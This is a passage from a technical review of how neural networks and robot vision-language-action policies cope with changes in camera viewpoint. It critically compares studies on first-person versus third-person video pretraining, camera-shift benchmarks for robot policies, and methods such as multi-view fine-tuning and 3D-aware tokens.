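Pretraining on third-person video from Kinetics beat pretraining on first-person video from EPIC-Kitchens-100 by 13 points, even though the target task used first-person video. Kinetics had over three times as many videos and a much wider range of scenes. EPIC-Kitchens-100 shows only 37 people in 45 places, according to a table by Grauman and colleagues. Li and colleagues concluded that the diversity of third-person video plays a significant role, but their comparison changed diversity, size and viewpoint together. Pretraining on 90,000 Kinetics clips filmed in kitchens would have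 shown how much of the 13-point difference came from viewpoint.

The 13 points are also not a mismatch loss as defined in the first section. Measuring that loss would require a baseline network pretrained on first-person video like that in Charades-Ego, and kitchen clips are a poor substitute. Using the score from first-person pretraining as the baseline would give a loss of −13 points, which would wrongly suggest that pretraining on the mismatched viewpoint helps in itself.

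Li and colleagues, however, cite an earlier result, from the 2018 paper that introduced Charades-Ego, as evidence that third-person pretraining alone does significantly worse than first-person pretraining. Charades-Ego contains pairs of videos that show the same activity from both views. If the 2018 study compared the two halves of these pairs, it held the activities and probably the amount of video roughly equal, which could explain why pretraining on the matching view worked better.

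### What the auxiliary tasks added

Li and colleagues kept third-person pretraining but added three tasks meant to make the features more useful for first-person video. Existing models generated the labels for these tasks automatically:

- **Ego-Score:** a classifier estimates how much each Kinetics video resembles first-person video, and the network learns to predict that estimate.
- **Object-Score:** an ImageNet model estimates which objects appear in the video, and the network learns to predict its estimates.
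- **Interaction-Map:** a detector draws boxes around hands and the objects they touch. The frame becomes a grid in which each cell takes the confidence of the strongest box that overlaps it, or zero if there is none. The network learns to predict one grid for hands and another for objects.

Each task adds a loss, which is large when the network's prediction differs from the automatic label. The total loss in pretraining was

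total = action loss + 0.1 × Ego-Score loss + 0.5 × Object-Score loss + 1.0 × Interaction-Map loss

where the action loss measures errors in naming the action in the Kinetics video. After pretraining, Li and colleagues discarded the extra output layers and fine-tuned the network in the usual way.

Used alone, the Interaction-Map raised mAP by 1.22 points, the Object-Score by 0.80 and the Ego-Score by 0.32. The Ego-Score helped least, although it is the only task that directly concerns the difference between the two views. The full method also raised accuracy from 59.49% to 60.41% on Something-Something V2, a collection of object-handling videos that isn't a first-person dataset. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from learning to find hands and objects, which helps from any viewpoint.

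Many Kinetics videos looked partly like first-person video. Most had a low Ego-Score, but a large number scored higher, and clips of knitting or changing a tyre showed hands and objects prominently. Kinetics may resemble the varied-view set in Newell and Deng's synthetic experiment, where performance seemed to drop less after transfer. This could be another reason why third-person pretraining did so well, although no one has measured how closely the views in Kinetics overlap with those in Charades-Ego.

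### When more first-person video became available

Two years later, Wang and colleagues obtained better results without any third-person video. They hid 90% of each first-person clip and pretrained a vision transformer to reconstruct the hidden part. They then fine-tuned it to label the action in every frame and used its features to train a separate detector that finds where actions start and end.

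On Ego4D, a mid-sized version of the model reached 16.3% mAP, about 2.7 times the score of the original baseline, which was pretrained on Kinetics. It needed only 14,000 labelled action segments, compared with 240,000 labelled videos in Kinetics. Wang and colleagues started from a model pretrained on Ego4D and beat the best earlier result on Charades-Ego by 3.1 points.

These results suggest that first-person pretraining did badly in 2021 partly because the available data were too narrow. Ego4D has 931 participants, 25 times as many as EPIC-Kitchens-100. But the training method had changed too, and leaving out either the masked pretraining or the frame-labelling stage greatly reduced performance. Wang and colleagues found that, in their method, it was important to do the masked pretraining on first-person video, and that results were sensitive to the amount of that video.

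### Captions that match across views

Ohkawa and colleagues controlled the content more closely. They started with YouCook2, 176 hours of cooking videos from the web with captions for each step. They then asked 44 people to cook some of the same recipes at home while wearing head-mounted cameras, which produced 43 hours of first-person video called EgoYC2. The captions in both sets follow the same rules and vocabulary.

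The model had to divide each video into steps and describe them. The table shows CIDEr scores, which measure how well a caption matches a human-written one, with more weight on distinctive words. The middle column is for models trained only on EgoYC2. The next column is for models pretrained on YouCook2 and then trained on both datasets.

| First-person input | First-person training only | With third-person training | Improvement |
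|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 12.3 | 38.1 | 25.8 |
| Cropped around the hands | 22.2 | 46.3 | 24.1 |
| Cropped, with separate features for hands and objects | 29.6 | 52.5 | 22.9 |

A model trained only on third-person video scored just 3.6 on the whole frames, so third-person video was of little use on its own. It was very useful together with first-person video, which shows that a large test-shift gap doesn't imply that pretraining on the other view is worthless.

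Cropping the video to follow the hands steadies the picture and enlarges the action but doesn't change the camera angle. It improved the score by 8.2 points with third-person training and by 9.9 points without it, so motion and framing make first-person video hard to caption even for a model trained only on that view. The improvement from third-person training stayed almost the same after cropping, which suggests that cropping mainly made the task easier and did little to reduce the difference between the two views.

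Ohkawa and colleagues also trained the features so that a classifier could not identify which view they came from. They did this first for face shots and close-ups of hands within YouCook2, then for both sets together, which raised the score from 52.5 to 59.0.

A model transferred from YouCook2 to EgoYC2 has to handle steps about five times as long, as well as a new viewpoint. An average step lasts 19 seconds in YouCook2 and 103 seconds in EgoYC2, presumably because web videos are edited, while recordings of home cooks include the time they spend waiting.

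### From first-person to third-person video

Most work on transfer goes from third-person to first-person video, but the other direction also has practical uses. For example, a wall camera can monitor an elderly person at home, and few people would want to wear a head camera all day. *From My View to Yours* (Reilly, Govind and colleagues, 2025) presents a vision-language model for this situation, Ego2ExoVLM, which answers questions about video in words.

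During training, a teacher model receives the first-person video of an activity and answers a question about it. A student model receives the third-person video of the same moment and learns to give the teacher's answer. The student also has 16 extra learned inputs, called tokens, that help it pick out the relevant parts of the picture. After training, the student needs only third-person video.

Reilly and colleagues tested it on 3,881 multiple-choice questions about cooking videos from Ego-Exo4D. They based the questions on the first-person view and removed any that could not be answered from the third-person view. All the models in the table start from pretrained VideoLLaMA3.

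| Model | Video seen in the test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | Third-person | 71.2 |
| Fine-tuned on third-person video | Third-person | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuned on both views | Third-person | 66.0 |
| Fine-tuned with the teacher's answers | Third-person | 68.5 |
| Fine-tuned with the extra tokens | Third-person | 72.2 |
| Ego2ExoVLM (teacher's answers and tokens) | Third-person | 74.2 |
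| Teacher | First-person | 77.9 |

Ego2ExoVLM scored 8.5 points higher than the model fine-tuned on third-person video alone, but only 3.0 points higher than the original model, because that fine-tuning had lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. The extra tokens also account for much of the 8.5-point difference. The teacher's answers added 2.8 points without the tokens and 2.0 points with them, and these gains are a better estimate of how much first-person supervision helped.

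The teacher is the original model with its weights frozen, so the first and last rows compare the same model on two views of the same moments. It scored 6.7 points higher on first-person video. The model, activities and questions are the same in both rows, but motion and framing change along with the angle. The comparison also favours first-person video because the questions came from that view. Questions about a person's posture or place in the room might reverse the result.

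Ego2ExoVLM did better on other third-person videos, so the benefit was not limited to questions written from the first-person view. On four multiple-choice tests of everyday activities, it averaged 78.8%, compared with 76.9% for the original model and 75.0% for that model after fine-tuning on third-person video.

Reilly and colleagues argue that the two directions transfer different information. Third-person video mainly provides context, such as the layout of the room and the movement of the body. First-person video shows what the hands are doing, which a model then has to recover from a few pixels in a third-person picture. This difference is a plausible reason for an asymmetry between the two directions, but their experiments tested only one.

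### Training and testing with both views

Ego-Exo4D can be used to test whether training on an additional view helps. One task is to classify first-person video of a single step, such as fitting a tyre, using 278 possible labels. Adding third-person video to the training data lowered the accuracy of a model pretrained on Kinetics from 35.93% to 31.04%. It raised the accuracy of a model pretrained on both Ego4D and Ego-Exo4D from 37.72% to 38.76%. For the same kind of model pretrained on Ego4D alone, accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

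The best result, 41.53%, came from a model first trained to match first-person and third-person clips of the same moment. This fits the results of Reilly and colleagues, who gained only 0.3 points by mixing the two views in fine-tuning, since adding the other view alone does little to make a model connect the two.

In another task, the model receives both videos and the outline of an object in one of them, and has to find the object in the other. The task is done in both directions. The table gives the intersection over union, in per cent, for four versions of the baseline models.

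| Method | From first-person to third-person | From third-person to first-person |
|---|---|---|
| XSegTx, which uses single frames | 18.99 | 27.14 |
| XMem, which tracks objects over time, without fine-tuning | 19.28 | 16.56 |
| XView-XMem, fine-tuned on both views | 14.84 | 21.37 |
| XView-XMem combined with XSegTx | 34.90 | 25.00 |

Grauman and colleagues write that all the models did worse at finding objects in the third-person view, and suggest this is because objects there are often tiny or hidden. However, their table shows this for only two of the four methods, and the best method did almost 10 points better in the third-person view. The text also includes scores that don't appear in the table, so it may describe an earlier set of results. These figures don't establish whether finding objects is harder in the third-person or the first-person view.

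The task also differs from transfer between pretraining and fine-tuning because the model sees both views during the test. The first-person videos have less labelled data, with 742,000 object outlines compared with 1.1 million in the third-person videos, according to *Robust Ego-Exo Correspondence with Long-Term Memory* (2025).

### Equal amounts of video in both directions

A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured transfer in both directions with equal amounts of data. The amounts can differ even when the recordings are synchronised. In *Keystep Recognition using Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for example, the model trained on all the cameras had more training samples than the model trained on the head camera alone, because each view counted as a separate sample.

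*EgoExo-WM* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of transfer from third-person to first-person video. It trains a model to predict what a person will see next from their body movements. Some versions trained only on first-person video, while others added either raw third-person video or third-person video converted into synthetic first-person video. All had the same total training budget. The version with converted video did best overall. Its advantage over the version with raw third-person video is evidence that the view itself matters, since both used third-person recordings. But conversion changes the framing and motion as well as the angle, and the study did not test transfer to third-person video.

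Researchers could measure the asymmetry with Ego-Exo4D. They would pretrain one network on the head-camera videos and another on the same number of hours from tripod cameras, then fine-tune separate copies of each network on first-person and third-person video from recordings that neither had seen. Those four models would supply every term in the formula for transfer asymmetry. Both networks would have to start from random weights, because Kinetics pretraining already includes third-person video. The choice of tripod camera would matter too, and using all four tripod cameras would give the third-person network four times as much video.

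The main limitation would be scale. Ego-Exo4D has 5,035 recordings averaging 2.6 minutes, or about 220 hours from each camera position, while Kinetics-400 has roughly 830 hours if its clips average ten seconds. Ego-Exo4D also covers only 43 activities, so the results of a fair comparison on it might not hold for models pretrained on much larger and more varied collections.

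## Robot policies when the camera moves

Many robots use one camera fixed in the room and another on the wrist. A policy, the program that controls the robot, turns their images into movements. Much recent work uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a pretrained vision-language model and learn to output actions. In one simulated test, moving the room camera cut a VLA's success rate from 95.2% to 4.3%, with the same task and objects. Other models lost far less, and a wrist camera explains part of the difference.

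### From pixels to arm movements

OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has a fairly simple design. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, describe how it chooses an action:

1. Two pretrained image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, turn the camera image into features, which the model joins together.
2. A small network converts these features into the format in which a language model receives words.
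3. The language model, Llama 2, processes them together with an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate".
4. It outputs an action as a few numbers for the gripper's movement, rotation, and opening or closing. Each number takes one of 256 values.

The robot carries out the action, takes a new picture and repeats the process. Other VLAs differ mainly in how they produce actions. OpenVLA-OFT predicts all its actions in one pass as continuous numbers, and π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, generates them with a separate, smaller network.

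OpenVLA was pretrained on more than 970,000 demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Models like it are then fine-tuned on demonstrations of the tasks they will perform. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that these demonstrations often come from one fixed camera. The model does not receive the camera's position. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes the relation between camera and robot as a hidden variable and argues that a policy memorises how image positions correspond to movements.

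A simplified example shows what can go wrong. A camera looks straight down at a table from a point 40 cm in front of the robot's base, and each centimetre of table takes up 10 pixels. A cup 100 pixels beyond the middle of the picture is 10 cm further out, so the policy can learn the rule

reach = pixels / 10 + 40

and reach 50 cm for the cup. If someone moves the camera 5 cm further from the base, the same cup appears only 50 pixels beyond the middle. The policy now reaches 45 cm and closes the gripper 5 cm short of a cup that it has recognised correctly.

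A policy could instead compare the cup with the gripper in the same picture. If the gripper appears 200 pixels short of the cup, it has to move 20 cm further, even if the camera has slid along the table. Both rules fit demonstrations from one fixed camera equally well, so training doesn't favour the one that still works after the camera moves. The memorised rule may be easier to learn, because many policies also receive the gripper's position from the robot's sensors and don't need to find it in the picture.

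Turning the camera can cause larger errors than sliding it. At a distance of 1 m, a 5-degree turn moves the centre of the picture about 9 cm across the scene, and a 10-degree turn moves it about 18 cm.

After a camera moves, the same pixels can require a different movement, as the first section explained. But for the same physical scene, the correct movement usually stays the same. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) states that this requires the policy to express its movements relative to the robot's base. Correct movements expressed relative to the camera change with the view. A camera-robust policy therefore needs invariant actions, even though its features can't be fully invariant.

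Tests on a real robot fit this explanation. Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *AnyCamVLA*, fine-tuned π0.5, a successor to π0, on 20 demonstrations of each of four tasks, using two fixed camera views. When they replaced one view with one from another position, the arm still moved close to the object or its destination but failed to grasp or place the object precisely.

### Ten models and seven kinds of change

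Fei and colleagues built their test on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. They generated 2,000 variations of these tasks for each of seven kinds of change. The camera changes affected only the third-person camera and took three forms:

- **Distance:** the camera moves back to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance.
- **Position around the scene:** it moves by 15 to 75 degrees on a sphere centred on the scene.
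- **Direction:** it stays in place but turns by 2 to 10 degrees.

The table shows the success rate in per cent. The last row gives the average loss in points, calculated from the rows above.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
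| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, third-person camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task groups together | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 83.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
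| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 | 67.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Average loss | – | 62.1 | 60.1 | 29.6 | 23.1 | 39.8 | 29.7 | 25.3 |

Camera changes caused the largest average drop in performance, but changes to the arm's starting pose were almost as damaging. Camera changes were worse for five of the ten models, and pose changes for the other five.

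The ranges of the changes also affect this comparison. A camera that has moved 75 degrees around a table shows a very different scene, though Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. The results table combines such moves with turns of only 2 degrees and doesn't report them separately. For the starting pose, the researchers changed the arm's joint positions by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which would be about 6 to 29 degrees.

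These losses are test-shift gaps, measured in success rates instead of accuracy. Good results with the familiar camera did not predict smaller losses. π0 succeeded more often than π0-fast on unchanged tasks, but when the camera moved, its success rate fell to 15.8%, while π0-fast still succeeded 66.4% of the time. The models share a basic design, but π0-fast compresses a sequence of actions into a few tokens. Fei and colleagues credit the robustness of both models to diverse training data. That can't explain the 51-point difference between them, and no experiment isolated the effect of the action format.

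Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA, despite being pretrained on many robots and then fine-tuned, succeeded in only 1.1% of tasks with a moved camera. They did not vary the pretraining data, so the study can't show how much the pretraining helped. They also fine-tuned one model on varied camera positions but did not test transfer in the opposite direction, so the study can't show whether transfer works better in one direction than the other.

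Changes to the object layout provide some evidence that policies memorise positions. Fei and colleagues separated the layout tests into those that added distracting objects and those that moved the target. Five models, including both versions of π0, lost little when distracting objects appeared, but success dropped a great deal when the target moved. These models could apparently ignore irrelevant objects but still depended on finding the target in its usual place. (A later section discusses what happened when the instructions changed.)

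### What a wrist camera protects

The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT in the table provide the clearest evidence about wrist cameras. When the room camera moved, the version with a wrist camera had a 59.7% success rate, compared with 16.8% for the version without one. Their success rates on unchanged tasks differed by only 1.8 percentage points.

A wrist camera moves with the hand, so each point in its image always corresponds to the same direction relative to the gripper, wherever the third-person camera is. In a further test, Fei and colleagues replaced the third-person image with a black frame but kept the wrist image. Three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. With both images black, success fell almost to zero, so the wrist image supplied much of the visual information the models needed.

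The wrist camera may also explain some of the lighting results. Lighting changes did little harm in the earlier object recognition experiments, but OpenVLA, a robot policy, lost 72 points when the lighting changed. Fei and colleagues point out that OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA use only third-person images. They suggest that lighting affects the wrist camera's close-up view less than the view of the whole scene.

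With new starting poses, the third-person-only version did better than the version with a wrist camera, at 43.7% against 37.2%. This is likely because changing the arm's joints also moves the wrist camera, so it starts the task with a new viewpoint, while the third-person camera's viewpoint stays the same. If so, some of the loss in the starting-pose column is also due to viewpoint.

Adding a wrist camera doesn't guarantee robustness, since π0 also takes several camera images and still fell to 15.8%. It also means one more camera can slip. Heo and colleagues moved each camera separately while π0.5 performed the ten longest LIBERO tasks. With both cameras in place, it succeeded on these tasks 92.4% of the time.

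| Camera moved | Small change (%) | Medium change (%) | Large change (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room camera | 85.6 | 46.8 | 14.6 | 49.0 |
| Wrist camera | 40.8 | 39.8 | 5.2 | 28.6 |

Heo and colleagues conclude that π0.5 depends more on its wrist camera. The averages alone don't establish this, because the levels are not the same physical distance for the two cameras, but they also report that moving the wrist camera by 3 cm can halve the success rate. In the *RoboLab* benchmark from the first section, success also depended on keeping the wrist camera near its usual position. In a robot with both cameras, the wrist mount may therefore need at least as much care as the tripod.

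### Where the damage arises

A VLA could perform worse after the camera moves either because it locates objects incorrectly or because it locates them correctly but chooses the wrong movement. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue for the first explanation. They divide a VLA into spatial modelling, done by the image encoder, and physical modelling, done by the language model and the part that generates actions.

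With a room camera and a wrist camera but no adaptation, the robot policy π0.5 succeeded in 48.5% of LIBERO tasks from new camera positions. It succeeded in 96.2% under new lighting, 96.0% with new textures and 93.5% with image noise, so viewpoint was a particular weakness.

To find the source, they froze the whole model and inserted a very small correction after the image encoder:

new features = (1 + γ) × old features + β

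Each image patch has 2,048 features, and γ and β each contain one number per feature. The correction rescales and shifts the features in the same way for every patch, so it has only 4,096 trainable numbers. Training it on one demonstration per task raised the success rate at the new camera positions to 87.1%.

This is good evidence that the model keeps its skills when the camera moves. The correction is too small to teach the model to grasp, and it can't reconstruct the scene from the old angle because it treats all patches alike. The frozen parts of the model must already have been able to act from the new views, given suitable features.

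It is weaker evidence that the encoder is at fault, because changing one part of a system can correct an error that comes from another part. In the overhead-camera example, the policy reached 5 cm short because it still used the rule "pixels / 10 + 40". Adding 50 to the pixel count before applying the rule would fix this, but so would changing the 40 in the rule to 45. The pixel count was correct, but the relation between the picture and the arm had changed.

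Li and colleagues also adapted the whole model, with 467 million trainable parameters, and reached 90.3%, but they did not try adapting only the part that generates actions. If a similarly small correction to that part worked equally well, the results would no longer favour spatial modelling as the source. It would also help to measure directly whether the encoder's features still give the correct positions of the cup and the gripper after the camera moves.

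The loss also varies widely between tasks. With the same new camera positions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 90.0% of the tasks in LIBERO's Spatial group but 15.7% of those in its Object group. Heo and colleagues found a similar gap with large movements of the room camera, at 91.0% and 15.4%. For π0.5, the order was reversed, at 48.2% and 68.8%. All the Spatial tasks involve putting a black bowl on a plate, while the Object tasks involve ten different groceries, so perhaps OpenVLA-OFT needed the room camera less for the bowl. Neither study tested this explanation, but the results show that an average over tasks can hide very high and very low success rates.

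### How far the camera has to move

The LIBERO-Plus results cover such a wide range of camera positions that it is hard to tell how much harm a small bump would do. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller camera movements on seven VLAs. The study used 22 kinds of disturbance, including delayed commands and faulty position sensors, each at three levels. Each model's success rate at each level comes from 200 attempts.

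The table shows the results for five of the models when the camera turned and shifted by up to the stated amounts. The last column shows their results under the strongest change in brightness, for comparison.

| Model | No disturbance (%) | 5° and 1 cm (%) | 10° and 3 cm (%) | 15° and 5 cm (%) | Strongest brightness change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 68.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 | 74.5 |
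| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 58.5 | 43.0 | 29.5 | 65.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 63.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 | 61.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 49.5 | 66.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 24.5 | 45.0 |

The first column is a poor baseline for the others. With light image compression, which is barely visible, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Such a large drop suggests that the disturbed runs also differed from the undisturbed ones in some other way, so comparing the disturbances with each other is safer. At the smallest level, π0.5 did only 5.5 points worse with a moved camera than with changed brightness (68.5% against 74.0%). At the largest level, the difference was 43 points.

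On average, covering part of the picture did more damage in this benchmark than moving the camera or any other disturbance, leaving models with 32.7% of their undisturbed success rate. Strong motion blur reduced π0.5 to 0.5% but left TBD-VLA at 64.5%.

Studies that report similar angles can give very different results. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* found that a 15-degree shift reduced the success rate of π0, trained on a single viewpoint, to 6.3%. In tests by Heo and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 45.0% of tasks after the largest room-camera movements, which reached 60 degrees and 15 cm. Its success rate in LIBERO-MOR was lower, at 31.5%, even though the camera moved by at most 15 degrees and 5 cm.

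One likely reason is how the camera moved. Heo and colleagues moved the room camera around a point on the table, so the work area probably stayed near the middle of the picture. Turning a camera 15 degrees on the spot shifts the centre of the picture by about 27 cm at a distance of 1 m, which could push the objects towards the edge. Orbiting the table reveals new sides of the objects, but a policy that relies on memorised image positions may tolerate that better than a shift of the whole picture. The lower baseline in LIBERO-MOR probably also contributed.

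### An earlier study on a real robot

Camera sensitivity was a problem before the current VLAs. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, trained a mobile robot on more than 115,000 human demonstrations. The robot's head, which holds the cameras, had the same orientation in every demonstration. They then tested it on picking up six objects, changing one factor at a time.

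| Condition | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.7 |
| New background | 88.9 |
| New lighting | 83.3 |
| New distracting objects | 80.6 |
| New table texture | 52.8 |
| New head orientation | 45.8 |

The order of the last two changes is uncertain, because the study's design implies 24 attempts with new head orientations and 36 with new table textures, and a few different outcomes could reverse them. Both are much more clearly separated from the easier changes. The same patterned paper lowered success far more on the table than on the wall behind it, so the effect of a new texture depends on where it appears.

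Xie and colleagues also built a simulation to vary the training conditions. Increasing the number of training environments from 5 to 100 reduced the generalisation gap for every factor, from as much as 40 points to less than 10. The camera position varied by only 2.5 cm in any direction across these environments. Extending that range to 7.5 cm roughly doubled the gap. A policy can learn to cope with different camera positions if its training includes them, but a wider range requires more examples.

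General visual pretraining did not replace this variety. Xie and colleagues trained policies on features from CLIP and from R3M, a model pretrained on first-person videos of people. The policies did well in the training environments but much worse under many of the changes. Adding robot demonstrations of other tasks, such as opening a fridge, helped more and improved success on the real robot under all the changes. Those demonstrations all used the same head orientation, so the improvement can't have come from seeing new orientations, although the robot's base did start in different places.

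A moved camera often sees a different background too, so several things may change at once. The evidence conflicts on how much harm combined changes do. In the simulation by Xie and colleagues, most pairs of changes were about as harmful as the worse change alone. Fei and colleagues found that pairs harmed OpenVLA-OFT more than they would if the effects were independent. For example, if two changes each leave 80% of successes, independent effects would leave 64% when combined. The studies used different policies and tasks, so a robot that passes separate tests for camera and lighting still needs a test with both.

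### Cameras on different vehicles

Carmakers face a similar problem when they use one perception model in several vehicles, because a van's cameras are higher than a small car's and may point at a different angle. In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) trained two models to turn images from a vehicle's cameras into a map of its surroundings seen from above. They trained both on one arrangement of cameras, then tested them after changing the cameras' height, vertical angle or horizontal angle. For one model, Cross View Transformers, a 10-degree change in vertical angle reduced the overlap between the predicted and correct maps by 17%.

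Simple geometry explains why the angle matters. On a flat road, the distance to the point where a car's tyres touch the ground is

distance = camera height / tan(angle below the horizon)

If a level camera is 1.5 m above the road and a car's tyres appear 5 degrees below the middle of the picture, the car is about 17 m away. If the camera tilts down by 2 degrees, tyres at the same place in the picture are 7 degrees below the horizon, and the car is about 12 m away. A network that had learned distances from the level camera would place the car about 5 m too far away.

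These models produce a map but don't steer the vehicle, so the loss occurs before any decision about how to move. Li and colleagues argue that moving the camera also disrupts a VLA's estimate of where things are, and these results make that plausible. But a VLA doesn't have to produce a map, and its errors could arise later, when it turns image features into movements.

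## Methods that reduce the loss

Researchers have tried to reduce these losses by training on more views, building 3D geometry into the model, training on two views of the same moment, and correcting for a new camera after training. Several of these methods bring large gains, but some tests use camera positions close to those in the training data, and some methods lower performance from the original view.

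### More views in training

The most direct remedy is to fine-tune on pictures from many angles. In an early example, *Object Identification from Few Examples by Improving the Invariance of a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2016), Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues took a network pretrained on web images and fine-tuned it on pictures of objects taken by iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. This made the features less sensitive to changes such as rotation and scale, which helped the robot identify objects from few labelled examples.

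Later work searches for the views that cause the most errors and trains on those. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, proposed a method called VIAT, which works as follows:

1. For each object, pictures from several known positions train a neural radiance field, a model that can then render the object from any position.
2. A search adjusts a distribution over the camera's position and direction so that it produces views the classifier often gets wrong. The distribution has several peaks, because an object can have several separate ranges of difficult angles.
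3. The classifier trains on renders from this distribution together with ordinary images.

The method looks for the network weights that minimise

Σ max over p of [average error on views drawn from p + λ × entropy(p)]

where the sum runs over the objects, p is the distribution of camera positions, λ is a constant, and the entropy measures how spread out p is. The entropy term stops the search from settling on a single bad angle. Ruan and colleagues also found that difficult angles for one object are often difficult for others in its class, so objects in a class share their distributions during training.

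They built IM3D, a set of 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 ImageNet classes, and report that VIAT made both older and newer kinds of network significantly more robust to viewpoint. But the method requires a lot of computation. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, reports that training a ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects takes about 400 hours on a graphics processor. It also reports that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

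Omniview-Tuning adapts models such as CLIP with less computation. Its training set has 4.6 million image-caption pairs of about 95,000 objects. Some are 3D models rendered from 100 random camera positions in the upper hemisphere, and the rest are real objects filmed on video. An existing vision-language model generated the captions. The researchers had to give it each object's category because it often misnamed objects seen from odd angles.

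Before each pass through the data, the method computes an average feature list for every object and finds the five views furthest from it. The training loss is then

loss = caption loss + λ × Σ distance(outlying view, object's average)

so training pulls the outlying views towards the average while it continues to match images with captions. Leaving the other views alone is meant to preserve the original features. For the same reason, training changes only small added modules, which have 6.6 million weights in a model of 151 million.

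The table shows accuracy for the smallest and largest versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, when they match images with class names. CIFAR-100 contains tiny pictures of everyday things. The last four rows are viewpoint tests. ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+ contain difficult views found by adversarial search, OOD-CV-Pose has photographs of objects in unusual poses, and MIRO shows 120 objects from many sides.

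| Test images | Smallest, before (%) | Smallest, after (%) | Largest, before (%) | Largest, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.5 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8 | 65.0 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.0 | 50.3 | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1 | 59.5 | 53.2 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet-V | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.7 | 72.2 |
| OOD-CV-Pose | 46.9 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| MIRO | 33.0 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 50.0 |

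The average gain on the four viewpoint tests was 9.6 points for the smallest model and 8.9 for the largest. Much of this came from ImageNet-V+, and without that test the gains were 5.3 and 6.4 points. The training set includes objects from IM3D, which comes from the same project as ImageNet-V+, so the training set and the test may share objects. The gain was also smaller when the original model was better. For the largest version of MetaCLIP, another relative of CLIP, the average rose by only 1.8 points, and accuracy on OOD-CV-Pose and MIRO fell slightly.

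Results on ordinary images were mixed. ImageNet accuracy rose, but the fine-tuning data included ImageNet's own training images, so the rise doesn't show that a model can learn new viewpoints without getting worse on ordinary images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R fell by almost 11 points for the smallest model and by 3 to 5 points for the largest. Ruan and colleagues describe the loss as minimal because they average over several tests, and an 8-point gain on one of them offset part of the smallest model's losses.

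The gains also carried over only partly to LLaVA-13B, a model that describes pictures. With the adapted encoder, its success rate at describing objects in ImageNet-V+ rose from 21.2% to 26.4% on the strictest measure. On photographs of real objects in unusual poses, it barely changed, from 48.6% to 48.2%.

For robots, adding views means recording or rendering demonstrations from more cameras. Heo and colleagues re-rendered LIBERO demonstrations from 50 room-camera positions and fine-tuned π0.5 on them. Average success with a moved room camera rose from 69.9% to 87.2%, but for the smallest movements it fell from 92.4% to 87.6%. On the ten longest tasks, success from the original camera declined as fine-tuning continued, even when the new views covered all ten tasks. When the new views covered only one task, success from new views on the other nine fell. Adding views of one task may therefore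 not prepare a robot for a moved camera in its other tasks.

### Building 3D geometry into the model

Another approach is to make the network estimate where things are in space, as *Learning Viewpoint-Agnostic Visual Representations by Recovering Tokens in 3D Space* (Shang, Das and Ryoo, 2022) does. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and turns each one into a list of features called a token. Normally, the only position a token records is the patch's place in the flat picture. The paper adds a layer, 3DTRL, that estimates each patch's depth and the camera's position and direction. The layer uses these estimates to calculate the patch's 3D coordinates and adds an encoding of the coordinates to the token.

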